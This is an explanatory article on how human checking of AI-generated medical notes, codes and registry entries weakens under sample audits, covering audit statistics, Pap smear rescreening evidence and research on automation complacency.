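# Human checking of AI-processed medical records: how oversight weakens when staff audit only a sample

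## How AI changed record work from entering to checking

In human checking of AI-processed medical records, clinicians, coders and clerks review the notes, codes and data fields that software has produced. They work on charts, a chart being a patient's medical record or the part of it being processed. People once wrote and copied everything in charts. Software now does a growing share of that work, and the staff who used to enter information read what the software has entered, checking every item in some places and only a fraction in others. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, describes a shift in the clinician's role "from decision-maker to AI reviewer". It adds that this arrangement assumes people review AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. The assumption matters more when staff check only a sample, because errors they miss there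 also distort what the organisation believes about the records nobody opened.

### One visit, from conversation to registry

Doctors traditionally took notes during a consultation and worked them up into a summary afterwards, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office. With an ambient scribe, software listens to the consultation and drafts the note, and the doctor checks the draft for accuracy. The briefing cites a study in which scribes cut documentation time by 20%, or two minutes per appointment. Comparing the draft closely with what the patient said would use up some of that time. The briefing also cites American Medical Association surveys in which the share of clinicians using AI for documentation or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

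Next, a medical coder reads the note and related documents and assigns the standard diagnosis and service codes that go on the insurance claim. Dai, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* that this takes a certified coder in Taiwan about 22 minutes per inpatient record. In their 13-week randomised trial with ten coders, AI assistance cut coding time while accuracy held steady. Tools that suggest codes for a coder to review are already widely used, and newer ones can assign the codes without a coder.

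Your Health, an American care group for older people, began using such an autonomous system, made by the company Fathom, in October 2025. According to the companies' figures, reported by Pennic (2026) in *Your Health Deploys Fathom Autonomous Medical Coding Platform Across All Service Lines*, the software codes 95.5% of about a million visits a year without human intervention, and accuracy rose from 96.3% under human coders to 98.3%. If that accuracy is a share of visits, roughly 16,000 machine-coded visits a year have a wrong code. Oracle Health, a larger supplier, also added automated coding of clinicians' fees to its AI product in August 2026, according to Pennic (2026) in *Oracle Health Launches Automated Coding, Dictation, and AI Chart Review*.

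Because the patient has cancer, the chart also feeds a cancer registry, a database for following cases across a whole population. Registrars have filled it by chart abstraction, which means reading pathology reports, operation notes and radiology reports and entering selected facts into structured fields. *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction* (Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues, 2026) describes local registrars processing hundreds of cases a year and spending several hours on each. Software has taken over part of this work too. Slides from the National Cancer Institute in 2024 reported that a program was coding 23–27% of pathology reports by itself, with accuracy above 98%, and had reached 19 registries. The institute estimated that this saved about 14,000 staff hours a year.

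### Who checks, and when

In full review, a person checks every AI output before anyone uses it. For example, a doctor reads each scribe draft, and a coder accepts or rejects each suggested code. This takes some staff time on every record.

Exception review saves most of that time. The software attaches a confidence score to each output, sends the doubtful ones to staff and files the rest directly. In *Why autonomous coding without oversight creates financial risk*, the vendor IKS Health says its billing product sends charts that score below 90% to a human coder. Staff who review only these exceptions don't see the errors that the software makes with high confidence. *Large-scale deep learning for metastasis detection in pathology reports* (2025) gives an idea of how common such errors are. When the study's model judged every report, it found 89.4% of those with metastatic cancer. When it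 handed the least certain 27.1% of reports to people, it found 96.9% of the metastatic cases among the reports it kept. It missed the other 3.1% with high confidence, so they would not appear in an exception queue.

In a sample audit, a person checks only some outputs, usually after they have entered the record. The share that people check is the sampling rate. US cancer registries combine a random sample with exception review, and SEER's *Screening for Reportability* (2025), a chapter of the manual for the registries' shared software, sets out the routing:

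- Where the program is most confident, with accuracy above 97% for all fields together, it codes the pathology report without a person, apart from some tumour types that registries always send to staff.
- Where every field passes its own threshold but the report as a whole falls short, the program codes a portion of the reports, and a random sample goes to staff for quality control.
- Where the program cannot settle one of the fields, a registrar codes the report by hand. The screen shows up to three predicted values for each field, and the manual warns that all of them may be wrong.

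Under these rules, staff draw no random sample from the group of results the program is most confident about. Reports that the program classes as unrelated to a reportable cancer also leave the coding queue unread by a person, though the registry may still learn of a missed case from the hospital's own abstract.

Checking can correct individual records or measure how often the whole system makes errors. Full review and exception review mostly correct records. A sample audit corrects only the records in the sample and mainly serves to estimate the error rate. An exception queue is a poor basis for that estimate because the software fills it with hard cases.

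*Measuring and controlling medical record abstraction (MRA) error rates* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes a sample audit of purely human work. Staff at 30 US sites abstracted the charts of about 1,800 infants with opioid withdrawal. At each site, a second abstractor redid up to three of the first charts and then one random chart in every 25, without seeing how the first person had found the values. A site whose error rate exceeded a limit of just under 5% had to repeat the audit, and a site that failed again had to retrain its staff before continuing. The analysis covered 215 charts. Nearly 1,600 others never had a second abstractor, so the audit could improve them only indirectly, through clearer instructions and practice. It may well have done so, because the error rate fell by about half a percentage point with each round, but the study had no comparison group without audits.

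However a record reaches a reviewer, the result depends on reviewer sensitivity, the share of errors in the reviewed material that the reviewer catches. If a coder reviews twenty wrong codes and corrects fifteen, sensitivity is 75%. The other five are escaped errors, meaning errors that remain in the record after all checking is done. When staff audit only a sample, the errors in every unopened record escape too. Low sensitivity also makes the system look better than it is, because auditors don't report the errors they overlook.

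### What a checker looks for

The simplest error is a wrong value, where the field or sentence belongs in the record but its content is incorrect. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports such errors in notes that read fluently. Automatic checks catch a blood pressure of 900 but miss incorrect values that are plausible. Garza and colleagues point out that these can be found only by comparing them with the medical record.

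An invention is a statement with no basis in the source. In a London case that Nolan (2025) reported for *Fortune*, an AI tool called Annie produced a summary that wrongly said a patient had diabetes and suspected heart disease, and gave a fake address for a hospital. The man then received an invitation to a diabetic screening. Patient Safety Learning relays an NHS representative's explanation that a medical summariser, the member of staff responsible for the entry, checked the summary and spotted the mistake, but got distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one.

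Sometimes the fact is right but is filed under the wrong patient or the wrong date. Registry software has to link each incoming report to a person, and a wrong link puts a true finding in another patient's file, where it still looks plausible. Dates are often wrong too. Fuchs and colleagues tested five language models, current in late 2025, on the charts of 5,939 cancer patients. The best model gave the exact date of diagnosis or first treatment only about 55% of the time, though it came within 30 days about 85% of the time. The researchers treated the registry's dates as correct, but dates of diagnosis vary between sources, so some of these mismatches may not be the model's errors. A month's error might not matter to someone looking for trial candidates, but a registrar has to record a single date.

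Omissions are the hardest errors to see. An attentive reader may notice a wrong drug or an invented disease because it is on the page, but a draft that leaves out an allergy can still be accurate in every sentence. To find the gap, the checker has to start from the source and ask what should have been carried over. A doctor in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* described a visit with a patient who had metastatic cancer. They talked about weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure, but neither mentioned the cancer because both knew about it, and the note left it out. Other doctors in the study had learned to say body parts aloud, because the audio doesn't capture where a patient is pointing when they say "here".

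The obvious source for checking a scribe's note is the conversation, but some tools may not store recordings and transcripts, which GAO notes limits independent assessment of the tools' accuracy. An auditor who opens the note three weeks later can't check it from memory, as the doctor can when reviewing the draft. In the metastatic cancer case, even a perfect transcript would not have helped because nobody said the words, so the auditor would have needed the rest of the chart.

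### The human baseline

Notes written by people have the same faults. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared recordings of 49 visits at the US Department of Veterans Affairs with the clinicians' notes. Most notes left out one or more aspects of the visit, and only 31 accurately reflected the issues that patients had raised. Nearly half contained information absent from the transcript, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Study*, a news report on the research. Some of this information may be legitimate, such as a physical examination finding that the clinician didn't say aloud. Weiner, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *How accurate is the medical record?*, compared physicians' notes with concealed recordings of visits by people posing as patients and found that physicians had documented services they did not provide.

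*Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) provides the broadest baseline for structured data. The meta-analysis covers 93 papers from clinical research and registries, 84 of which were pooled after outliers were removed. Its error rates are per field, not per chart, calculated as the number of errors divided by the number of data values inspected.

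| Method | What happens | Pooled error rate (95% confidence interval) | Range, errors per 10,000 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart abstraction | A person finds facts in the record and enters them | 6.57% (5.51–7.72) | 70–2,784 |
| Optical scanning | Software reads marks or characters from forms | 0.74% (0.21–1.60) | 2–358 |
| Single entry | One person types in a completed form | 0.29% (0.24–0.35) | 4–650 |
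| Double entry | Two people type in the form separately and a third settles differences | 0.14% (0.08–0.20) | 4–33 |

People copy a completed form quite accurately, but they do much worse when they have to find a fact in a long record and decide what it means. AI extraction takes over this second job, so its error rate should be compared with the 6.57% of fields that people get wrong when they do it. The share of records that contain an error can be far higher than the per-field rate. At 6.57%, a chart with 20 abstracted fields contains 1.3 errors on average.

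The papers date from 1978 to 2008, before electronic forms with built-in checks became standard, and few were controlled studies. Counting rules alone can change an error rate by a factor of two or more. In the audit of infants' charts, the two abstractors disagreed on 2,394 values, but when staff checked the record, they found the first abstractor wrong on only 573. Those errors were 1.24% of all fields, or 3.04% of the fields that were filled in.

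Such results are scarce. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Medical Record Abstraction (MRA) Error Rates in an Observational Study*, cite a review in which only 8.3% of articles using abstraction reported measuring and controlling its error rate. However, a recent figure from radiation oncology is close to the old average. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, about 7.5% of routinely collected test data did not match the values from manual review.

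Manual record work is itself imperfect, and an AI system with human checkers can do better or worse. *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding* found that human coders outperformed automated coding of diagnoses from hospital outpatient letters, although a panel of clinicians found the automated codes acceptable in about 90% of cases. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, people verified facts that software had extracted, and this was faster and more accurate than fully manual review. That result depended on human verification, which is also fallible. The meta-analysis by Garza and colleagues cites inspection error of 16.4% to 30.0% in other disciplines. If those figures applied to charts and consisted mainly of misses, even a reviewer who opened every record would leave roughly 16% to 30% of the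 errors in place.

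## What checking a sample can and cannot reveal

Suppose a clinic's software processes 2,000 charts a week and gets 20 of them (1%) wrong. Staff check a random 5% of the charts, or 100, against their sources. On average, the sample includes one of the 20 wrong charts, and the other 19 go uncorrected however well the reviewers work. The clinic can still learn something about those 19 from the audit, but how much depends on how many charts staff check and how many errors they overlook.

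### The chance of catching at least one error

Write p for error prevalence (here the share of charts that are wrong), s for reviewer sensitivity and n for the number of charts checked. A chart drawn at random is wrong with probability p, and the reviewer notices a wrong chart with probability s. Each audited chart therefore produces a catch with probability ps and no catch with probability 1 − ps. For the whole audit to come up empty, that second outcome has to happen n times in a row, which has probability (1 − ps)^n. The chance of catching at least one error is what remains:

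1 − (1 − ps)^n

If 1% of charts are wrong (p = 0.01) and staff check 100 a week (n = 100), reviewers who notice 90% of errors (s = 0.9) have about a 60% chance of catching at least one each week. Reviewers who notice 40% (s = 0.4) have a 33% chance. Even perfect reviewers would have only a 63% chance, because more than a third of samples this size contain no wrong chart. Both values of s are plausible. If all the inspection errors that Garza and colleagues cite were misses, sensitivity would be 70% to 84%, and people who recheck Pap smears have had far lower sensitivity.

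An audit that catches one error can still leave most of the others uncorrected. On average, the audit corrects 20 × 0.05 × s errors a week, which is 0.9 at s = 0.9 and 0.4 at s = 0.4. At s = 0.4, staff correct an average of one error every two and a half weeks, while 49 others go uncorrected in that time.

### The number checked and the percentage checked

In the formula, detection depends on how many charts staff check, not on the size of the clinic. Checking a fixed percentage gives very different numbers of charts at clinics of different sizes. The table keeps p at 1%.

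| Charts a week | Sampling rate | Charts checked | Chance of a catch, s = 0.9 | Chance of a catch, s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 10 | 9% | 4% |
| 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 60% | 33% |
| 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 | over 99% | 98% |
| 20,000 | 0.5% | 100 | 60% | 33% |

A small practice that copies a hospital's rule of checking 5% of records learns almost nothing from a week's audit. The hospital could check only 0.5% of its records and still learn as much as the middle-sized clinic does.

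The share of all errors that an audit corrects is the sampling rate multiplied by s, so a 5% audit at s = 0.4 corrects 2% of errors in a clinic of any size. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, an opinion article, describes an insurer whose output rises from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 after it adopts AI, while the review team stays the same size and checks a smaller share. A team that still checks 100 decisions a week can estimate the error rate about as well as before, so the article is only partly right to treat this as a loss of oversight. But the team now checks 2% of decisions instead of 10%, and if the error rate hasn't changed, five times as many errors occur and the team corrects no more than it did before.

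Estimating an error rate takes far more records than catching a single error. Turner, Brennan and Dixon (1999), in *Final Report to the NHS Cervical Screening Programme*, examined this problem for a health service that sometimes had to decide whether to re-examine thousands of old cervical smears after a laboratory had missed abnormal cells. If reviewers find a serious abnormality in 0.5% of a sample of 1,000 slides, the 95% confidence interval for the number of cases in a full review of 10,000 is 6 to 94. At the same rate, the interval narrows to 19 to 81 with a sample of 2,000 and 30 to 70 with a sample of 5,000. Turner and colleagues suggested sampling about 2,000 slides before deciding on a full review of 10,000. At 100 charts a week, the clinic would need 20 weeks to check 2,000.

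### What a clean audit rules out

Reviewers with s = 0.4 will report no errors in about two weeks out of three, although the software makes 20 errors every week. At a 5% threshold, a clean sample is evidence only against error rates high enough that it would occur less than 5% of the time. The limit is where (1 − ps)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for small rates the limit is roughly ps = 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

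If reviewers who notice every error find none in 100 charts, the clinic can be 95% confident that at most about 3% of charts are wrong, or 60 a week. If reviewers notice only 40% of errors (s = 0.4), that upper bound rises to 7.5%, or 150 a week. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1% of charts are wrong, reviewers who notice every error would need to find none in about 300 charts in a row, and reviewers who notice 40% would need to find none in about 750.

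The results of these formulas depend almost entirely on the product of n and s. A hundred charts read at s = 0.4 provide about as much information as 40 charts read perfectly. A manager can therefore strengthen an audit by adding charts or by helping reviewers notice more, but adding charts can weaken the audit if reviewers then hurry.

### How reviewers' mistakes bias the measured rate

After some months, the clinic will want to report an error rate. If its reviewers miss some errors but never flag a correct chart, they will measure a rate of ps, where p is the true error rate and s is the share of errors they catch. If p is 1% and s is 0.4, the clinic would report 0.4%. It could recover the true rate by dividing the measured rate by s.

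Reviewers raise false alarms too, perhaps because they misread the source or because the source is ambiguous. Let f be the share of correct charts that they wrongly flag. The measured rate m then has two parts, real errors caught and correct charts flagged:

m = ps + (1 − p)f

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

p = (m − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. They usually write it in terms of specificity (1 − f), the share of correct items that pass.

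False alarms matter a great deal when errors are rare, because reviewers see many more correct charts that they could wrongly flag. If reviewers catch 40% of errors (s = 0.4) and wrongly flag 2% of correct charts, the clinic measures an error rate of 2.4%, more than double the true rate of 1%, and only about one flag in six is a real error. If they wrongly flag 0.6% of correct charts, the false alarms almost cancel out the missed errors. The clinic would then measure 0.99% and its audit would look accurate, even though reviewers missed 60% of the errors and 60% of their flags were wrong.

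The correction needs accurate values of s and f. Suppose the clinic believes that f is 2% when it is really 1.5%. If it measures 1.9%, the formula will give an error rate of about −0.3%. It is safer to check every flag against the source again before counting it, as staff did in the audit of infants' charts. That removes most false alarms, but the clinic still has to divide by s. Dividing by 0.4 makes the confidence interval two and a half times as wide, even if the clinic knows s exactly. Usually it has to estimate s separately, for instance with planted errors or second readers.

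### Accepting or rejecting a batch

An organisation can also use an audit to decide what to do with a batch of records, such as one week's charts. In acceptance sampling, a method from factory inspection, it sets a sample size and the most errors it will accept. If reviewers find more than that, staff hold the batch and check all of it, or send it back for reprocessing. In the infants' chart audit, a related rule applied to whole sites.

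Take the rule "check 100 charts and accept the batch if at most one error is found". The batch passes if reviewers find either no errors or exactly one, so the probability of acceptance is

(1 − ps)^100 + 100 × ps × (1 − ps)^99

The rule's operating characteristic curve plots the probability that a batch passes against the batch's true error rate. An ideal curve would stay at 100% up to the highest tolerable error rate, then drop straight to zero. With a sample of 100 charts, the curve falls gradually, and poor reviewers make it fall even more gradually.

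| True share of charts with an error | Batch accepted, perfect reviewer | Batch accepted, s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 91% | 98% |
| 1% | 74% | 94% |
| 2% | 40% | 81% |
| 3% | 19% | 66% |
| 5% | 4% | 40% |
| 10% | under 0.1% | 9% |

A reviewer who catches every error passes a batch with a 5% error rate about 4% of the time. A reviewer who catches only 40% of errors (s = 0.4) passes it 40% of the time, as often as a perfect reviewer passes a batch with a 2% error rate. The clinic could bring the figure back to about 4% by having the weaker reviewer check 250 charts and keeping the limit at one error.

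It could instead accept a batch only when reviewers find nothing. At s = 0.4, this would cut the pass rate of the 5% batch from 40% to 13%. But if the reviewers later improved, the same rule would hold back many more batches with few errors. Perfect reviewers would hold back 63% of batches with a 1% error rate. False alarms would also hold back good batches. If reviewers wrongly flagged 2% of correct charts, a flawless batch would pass even the original rule only 40% of the time.

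Repeated checks are more likely to catch a persistent fault. If 5% of charts were wrong every week, the chance of passing four weeks in a row at s = 0.4 would be only about 3%, but the clinic would have filed 400 wrong charts by the end of the fourth week.

### Errors that cluster

The detection formula holds for any pattern of errors, as long as staff draw charts individually and at random from the whole week. It fails when they draw charts in groups. Suppose all 20 wrong charts come from a single session with a faulty microphone, and the week has 100 sessions of 20 charts. A random sample of 100 charts will include at least one from the bad session 64% of the time. If auditors pull five complete sessions to save effort, they also read 100 charts, but they have only a 5% chance of picking the bad session.

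Software errors tend to cluster because one program handles every chart and can repeat a mistake wherever the same conditions arise. An update can change those conditions overnight. Suppose the clinic installs one on Wednesday night, the error rate jumps from 1% to 10%, and staff check 20 of Thursday's 400 charts. At s = 0.4, they have a 56% chance of catching at least one error, and 40 wrong charts are already in the records. If they catch only one, it will look like an ordinary error. Clean audits from earlier months are no evidence about the new version, and pooling the 20 weeks of audits needed for a precise estimate would average the two versions together. To measure how the current software performs, an auditor has to restart the count at each update. Insurance Thought Leadership recommends more review after a material change to a model, which shortens the wait for a new estimate.

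A random sample can also hide errors concentrated in one group of patients. If 5% of the clinic's patients speak through an interpreter, the weekly sample will contain about five of their charts. Suppose the software gets one in five of these patients' charts wrong and everyone else's right. The overall error rate is still 1%, and the weekly figure looks the same as if the errors were spread evenly. Checking the group separately helps little, because five charts are too few. Even with perfect reviewers, five clean charts rule out only error rates above 45%. If reviewers catch 40% of wrong charts (s = 0.4), five clean charts rule out nothing, since reviewers would pass five wrong charts in a row 8% of the time. The clinic needs a minimum number of charts from each group it cares about, which is one reason to depart from simple random selection.

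### Errors that are rare and severe

Most wrong charts do little harm. Suppose one error in 20 is dangerous, such as a missing allergy. The clinic then files one dangerous chart a week among 2,000. The weekly audit has a 4% chance of catching it at s = 0.9 and a 2% chance at s = 0.4. At s = 0.4, the clinic would wait about a year on average for its first catch. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one dangerous chart, it would have to check 15,000 charts, which would take nearly three years at 100 a week. About 150 dangerous errors would occur in that time.

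These figures hold only if reviewers notice dangerous errors as often as trivial ones. They may notice a wildly wrong dose more often and a missing allergy less often, so an average value of s can be too high or too low for a particular kind of error. A random audit of ordinary size is poorly suited to finding rare, severe errors, so an organisation that worries about allergies has to check them directly, in far more charts.

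### The 10% rule for Pap smears

US laboratories must recheck a sample of Pap smears, the slides that screeners examine for abnormal cells from the cervix. The sample comes from slides that a screener has called negative, which might otherwise get no second look. According to the inspection manual of CMS (2025), the federal agency that enforces laboratory standards, a laboratory must review at least 10% of these cases. A supervisor or a suitably experienced screener must do the second reading before the laboratory reports the results. The laboratory selects cases at random but must also include some from women with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. Laboratories that employ only suitably qualified pathologists are exempt from the 10% review but need another programme for detecting errors.

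The manual adds that screeners should not know which slides the laboratory will choose. A screener who knew could take extra care over those slides and hurry through the rest, so the audit would measure more careful work than most patients receive. Marking the notes due for audit wouldn't change how AI software drafts them, but the doctor who signs them might check them more carefully. The clinic should therefore draw its sample after the doctor has signed.

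Critics of the rule argue that it finds too little, and they are right at least for small numbers of slides. CDC's *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories* (1997) describes a laboratory that screens 1,000 slides and finds 20 abnormal ones. Rescreening all 980 negatives turns up five more, so the laboratory missed 5 of 25 abnormal slides, a false-negative rate of 20%. According to the guidance, a rate above 20% may indicate a problem. If the laboratory had rescreened only a tenth of its negatives, a perfect reviewer would have had a 41% chance of finding any of the five. A reviewer who notices 30% of abnormal slides would have had a 14% chance.

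The 10% review has also done badly in direct comparisons. Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review*, followed 6,135 smears for a year. The random review found 7 abnormal cases that routine screening had missed. Rapid prescreening, in which someone looks quickly at every slide before the full reading, found 132 and took only twice as long as the random review. The reported sensitivities imply that routine screening missed roughly 180 abnormal smears. A random tenth would contain about 18, so the reviewers caught around 40% of those in their sample.

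*100% rapid rescreening for quality assurance in a quality control program* describes another laboratory, where full review of a random tenth of 2,568 negative smears found no lesions. A quick second look at all the smears found 34 abnormal slides, most of them borderline. By the rule of three, a clean sample of about 257 slides puts the upper bound on the share of abnormal slides near 1.2%, but the quick look showed that the share was at least 1.3%. The sample may have contained no abnormal slides by chance, or the reviewer may have missed the few it contained.

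Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001), in *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, analysed 25,124 slides from a trial of an automated slide reader. They found that people who rescreened slides first read as negative missed 73% of the abnormal ones. This human rescreening cut the laboratory's false-negative rate by less than 1%. When the automated reader did the rescreening, it missed 34%.

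Misses on this scale limit the number of corrections and also bias the measured rate. According to *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009), most US laboratories that use rescreening report a screening sensitivity well above 95%, whereas large blinded studies put it at around 80%. The researchers' own laboratory at McGill University used rapid prescreening, estimated how much the prescreeners missed, and scaled up its measured false-negative rate to account for those misses, which gave a sensitivity of 85% to 88%.

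In *Automated Cytology Workload*, a comment to a federal advisory committee, Gill (2012) writes that "the worse the rescreening, the better the screening appears to be". A laboratory can report a false-negative figure of about 5% if its screeners catch 90% of abnormal slides and its rescreeners catch half of those missed. It can report much the same figure if screeners catch only 70% and rescreeners catch 12.5% of those missed. Gill adds that laboratories have little incentive to rescreen well. One laboratory he cites rescreened 200,000 tests in three months and found no errors by 33 of its 65 screeners.

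The sample is even weaker as a test of individual staff, yet CMS requires laboratories to compare each screener with the laboratory's overall figures and to use the 10% review when setting workload limits. If rescreeners notice 30% of the errors in the sample, a screener who calls 5,000 slides negative in a year, 25 of them wrongly, has a 47% chance that the review will find none of those errors. A screener who makes twice as many errors has a 22% chance. Gill warns that laboratories can discipline people unfairly based on such numbers.

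*Weekly rescreening of 10% of the total cervical Papanicolaou smears* defends the rule, calling its scheme worthwhile after rescreeners checked 3,097 slides and found seven errors in the initial reports. Pooling results also answers much of the complaint about statistical power. A Thai survey, *False-Negative Rate of Papanicolaou Testing*, gathered 330,075 rescreened smears from 124 laboratories over five years and found 0.63% of them abnormal. With so many slides, chance hardly affects the national average. Errors that rescreeners missed still affect it as much as they would in a small sample, because a larger sample does not raise s, the share of errors that rescreeners catch.

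Pap smear results don't translate directly into a value of s for charts. A rescreener looks for a few odd cells on a crowded slide, while a chart auditor can often compare an entry with a sentence in the source, which may be easier. But auditors can still borrow the idea of sampling results that nobody else will read. Cancer registries could do this with the pathology reports that their software codes most confidently, which staff don't currently sample. If accuracy on those reports exceeds 97%, a random sample of 300 should contain on average fewer than nine with an error, and reviewers with s = 0.4 should find no more than three or four of them. A noticeably higher count would be reason to doubt the 97%, once staff had ruled out false alarms.

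## Why people watch reliable automation less closely

Better software may lower s, the share of errors that reviewers catch. Since the early 1990s, experimenters have found that people supervising a machine that usually works miss many of its failures, especially when they have other work to do. Most of the participants monitored simulated aircraft instruments, so the results can't be used to estimate s for medical records. But the experiments did identify conditions that lower s, and several of them apply to a clerk who audits AI-written records between other duties.

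### Complacency, bias and loss of vigilance

Researchers use separate terms for three lapses, depending on what they measure.

| Term | Meaning | What researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Automation complacency | Monitoring an automated system less than the job needs, and so missing its failures | How often people check the machine, and what share of its failures they catch |
| Automation bias | Using a machine's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of information | How often people follow wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the machine gave no alert |
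| Vigilance decrement | The fall in detection as time spent watching for rare events goes on | Detection late in a session compared with detection early on |

Suppose a doctor said 15 mg, the AI scribe wrote 50 mg, and an auditor passed the note. An auditor who never opened the transcript was complacent. One who read "15" in the transcript but assumed the scribe's "50" was correct showed automation bias. If auditors catch such errors at 9 a.m. but miss them at 11, their vigilance has declined. All three lapses leave the same wrong dose in the record, so a clinic that only counts missed errors can't tell which lapse caused them.

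Complacency and bias overlap. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, traces both to how people divide their attention.

### Three tasks at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people did two experiments on a simple flight simulator, in four sessions of 30 minutes. In the main experiment, they had to keep a marker on target, manage the fuel supply and monitor a set of gauges, all at the same time. An automated routine dealt with the gauge malfunctions it detected. When it missed one, the participant had to notice and respond.

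The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. People caught 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied, a difference that appeared after about 20 minutes. High accuracy alone can't explain the result, because the constant condition included people whose routine always had low reliability. People seem to settle into watching a machine too little when its performance stays the same.

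In the second experiment, people only had to watch the gauges, and they caught nearly all the failures whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. The failures were easy enough to see, so people missed them in the first experiment because other tasks competed for their attention.

A clerk who audits charts between phone calls and appointment bookings resembles the people with three tasks, and a dedicated auditor resembles the people with one. If the figures carried over, 100 charts checked by the busy clerk would catch about as many errors as 33 read perfectly. They probably don't carry over in full, because a gauge malfunction comes and goes while the operator is looking elsewhere, but a chart is still there when the clerk opens it. The clerk can still read it too quickly, or read only the AI's entry and not the source, which is the nearest equivalent to not looking at the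 gauges.

Real equipment fails less often than the simulator did, so in 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman ran a study in which the automation failed only once per session. People doing several tasks often missed that failure, and they were more likely to miss it late in the session than early. People also miss things simply because they are rare, a separate cause that the next section covers.

Experts were affected too. Pilots showed the same pattern in the simulator, and experienced air traffic controllers were worse at spotting a conflict when their automated aid had missed it than when they had no aid. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not cure it. A later section covers a different remedy, returning the task to people from time to time. The review also finds that automation bias affects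 teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. A clinic therefore can't assume that knowing the codes well will protect certified coders from these lapses.

Putting the machine's output where people will look at it isn't enough to make them catch its failures. Participants still missed failures when experimenters laid the automated display over the steering task, where they were already looking. For the same reason, an audit log of which documents a reviewer opened can show that the reviewer skipped the source, but not whether a reviewer who opened it compared it with the entry.

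### An experiment that found no complacency

Four years before that simulator study, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) looked for the same effect in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* and did not find it. Forty students watched 16 aircraft on a simulated radar screen for two hours, looking for pairs flying at the same altitude on the same path. Half had a computer aid that announced such pairs but missed two of the 24, one early in the session and one near the end.

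The aided students caught 35 of the 40 conflicts that the computer missed (20 students with two each), and the unaided students caught 36. The first time the computer failed, the aided group took 28 seconds, compared with 14 for the unaided group, but by the end the two groups differed little. With so few misses, the study can't rule out a gap of 10 or even 15 percentage points, though a gap like the one between 33% and 82% would have been obvious.

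The design probably explains the result. The students had no other task, as in the single-task experiment of 1993. The researchers had also told the aided group that the computer would miss some conflicts and that serving as its backup was an important part of the job. Thackray and Touchstone suggest that this kept the students motivated, and they caution that a two-hour session is weak evidence about years of work with equipment that almost never fails. Their result is still encouraging for clinics, because a dedicated auditor who is clearly told to find the software's mistakes is in a similar position to those students.

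The study also recorded a vigilance decrement. Without the aid, students took an average of 20 seconds to spot two aircraft at the same altitude in the first hour and 30 seconds in the second. Among the conflicts that the researchers compared, both groups missed some entirely, but only in the last half hour. The students also had to watch for three Xs in place of an altitude reading, and they never missed those or became slower at finding them. Tiredness mainly affected events that people could detect only by comparing two pieces of information. A tired auditor may likewise go on catching errors like an impossible blood pressure, which automatic checks would catch anyway, but start missing errors like a plausible date that disagrees with the pathology report.

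### When looking less often makes sense

Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that missed failures do not prove complacency. Someone with several tasks has to look away from each of them some of the time, and it makes sense to look least often at the one that seldom fails. Even an ideal monitor would then miss some failures. In their view, a researcher who wants to show complacency must work out how often an ideal monitor would look, then show that people look less often.

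Checking fewer charts can be a sensible response to more reliable software rather than a sign of complacency, even though more of the remaining errors get through. Suppose a check takes four minutes, reviewers catch 90% of errors, and each missed error creates an average of 200 minutes of later work for the clinic. If 5% of charts are wrong, each check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.9 × 200 = 9 minutes of later work, more than the four minutes it takes. If the software improves and only 1% are wrong, each check saves 1.8 minutes and is no longer worth making. This result depends heavily on how the clinic weighs harm. If one error in 20 is dangerous and the clinic treats each dangerous error as equivalent to 10,000 minutes of work, a check saves about 6 minutes even at the 1% error rate, so it is worth making again.

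Bagheri and Jamieson tested the objection. Their *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the simulator's tasks and finds the one with the lowest penalty. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so in this task higher reliability did not justify monitoring less. When they applied the model to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a way that carried a higher penalty than necessary.

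This alone would suggest complacency, but the same people also became more efficient over time. If growing trust had made them careless, they should have become less efficient. They may instead have been learning how to divide their attention among unfamiliar tasks. The model therefore supports the finding that people monitored poorly but casts doubt on complacency, the usual explanation. Its results also depend on the costs chosen for the model.

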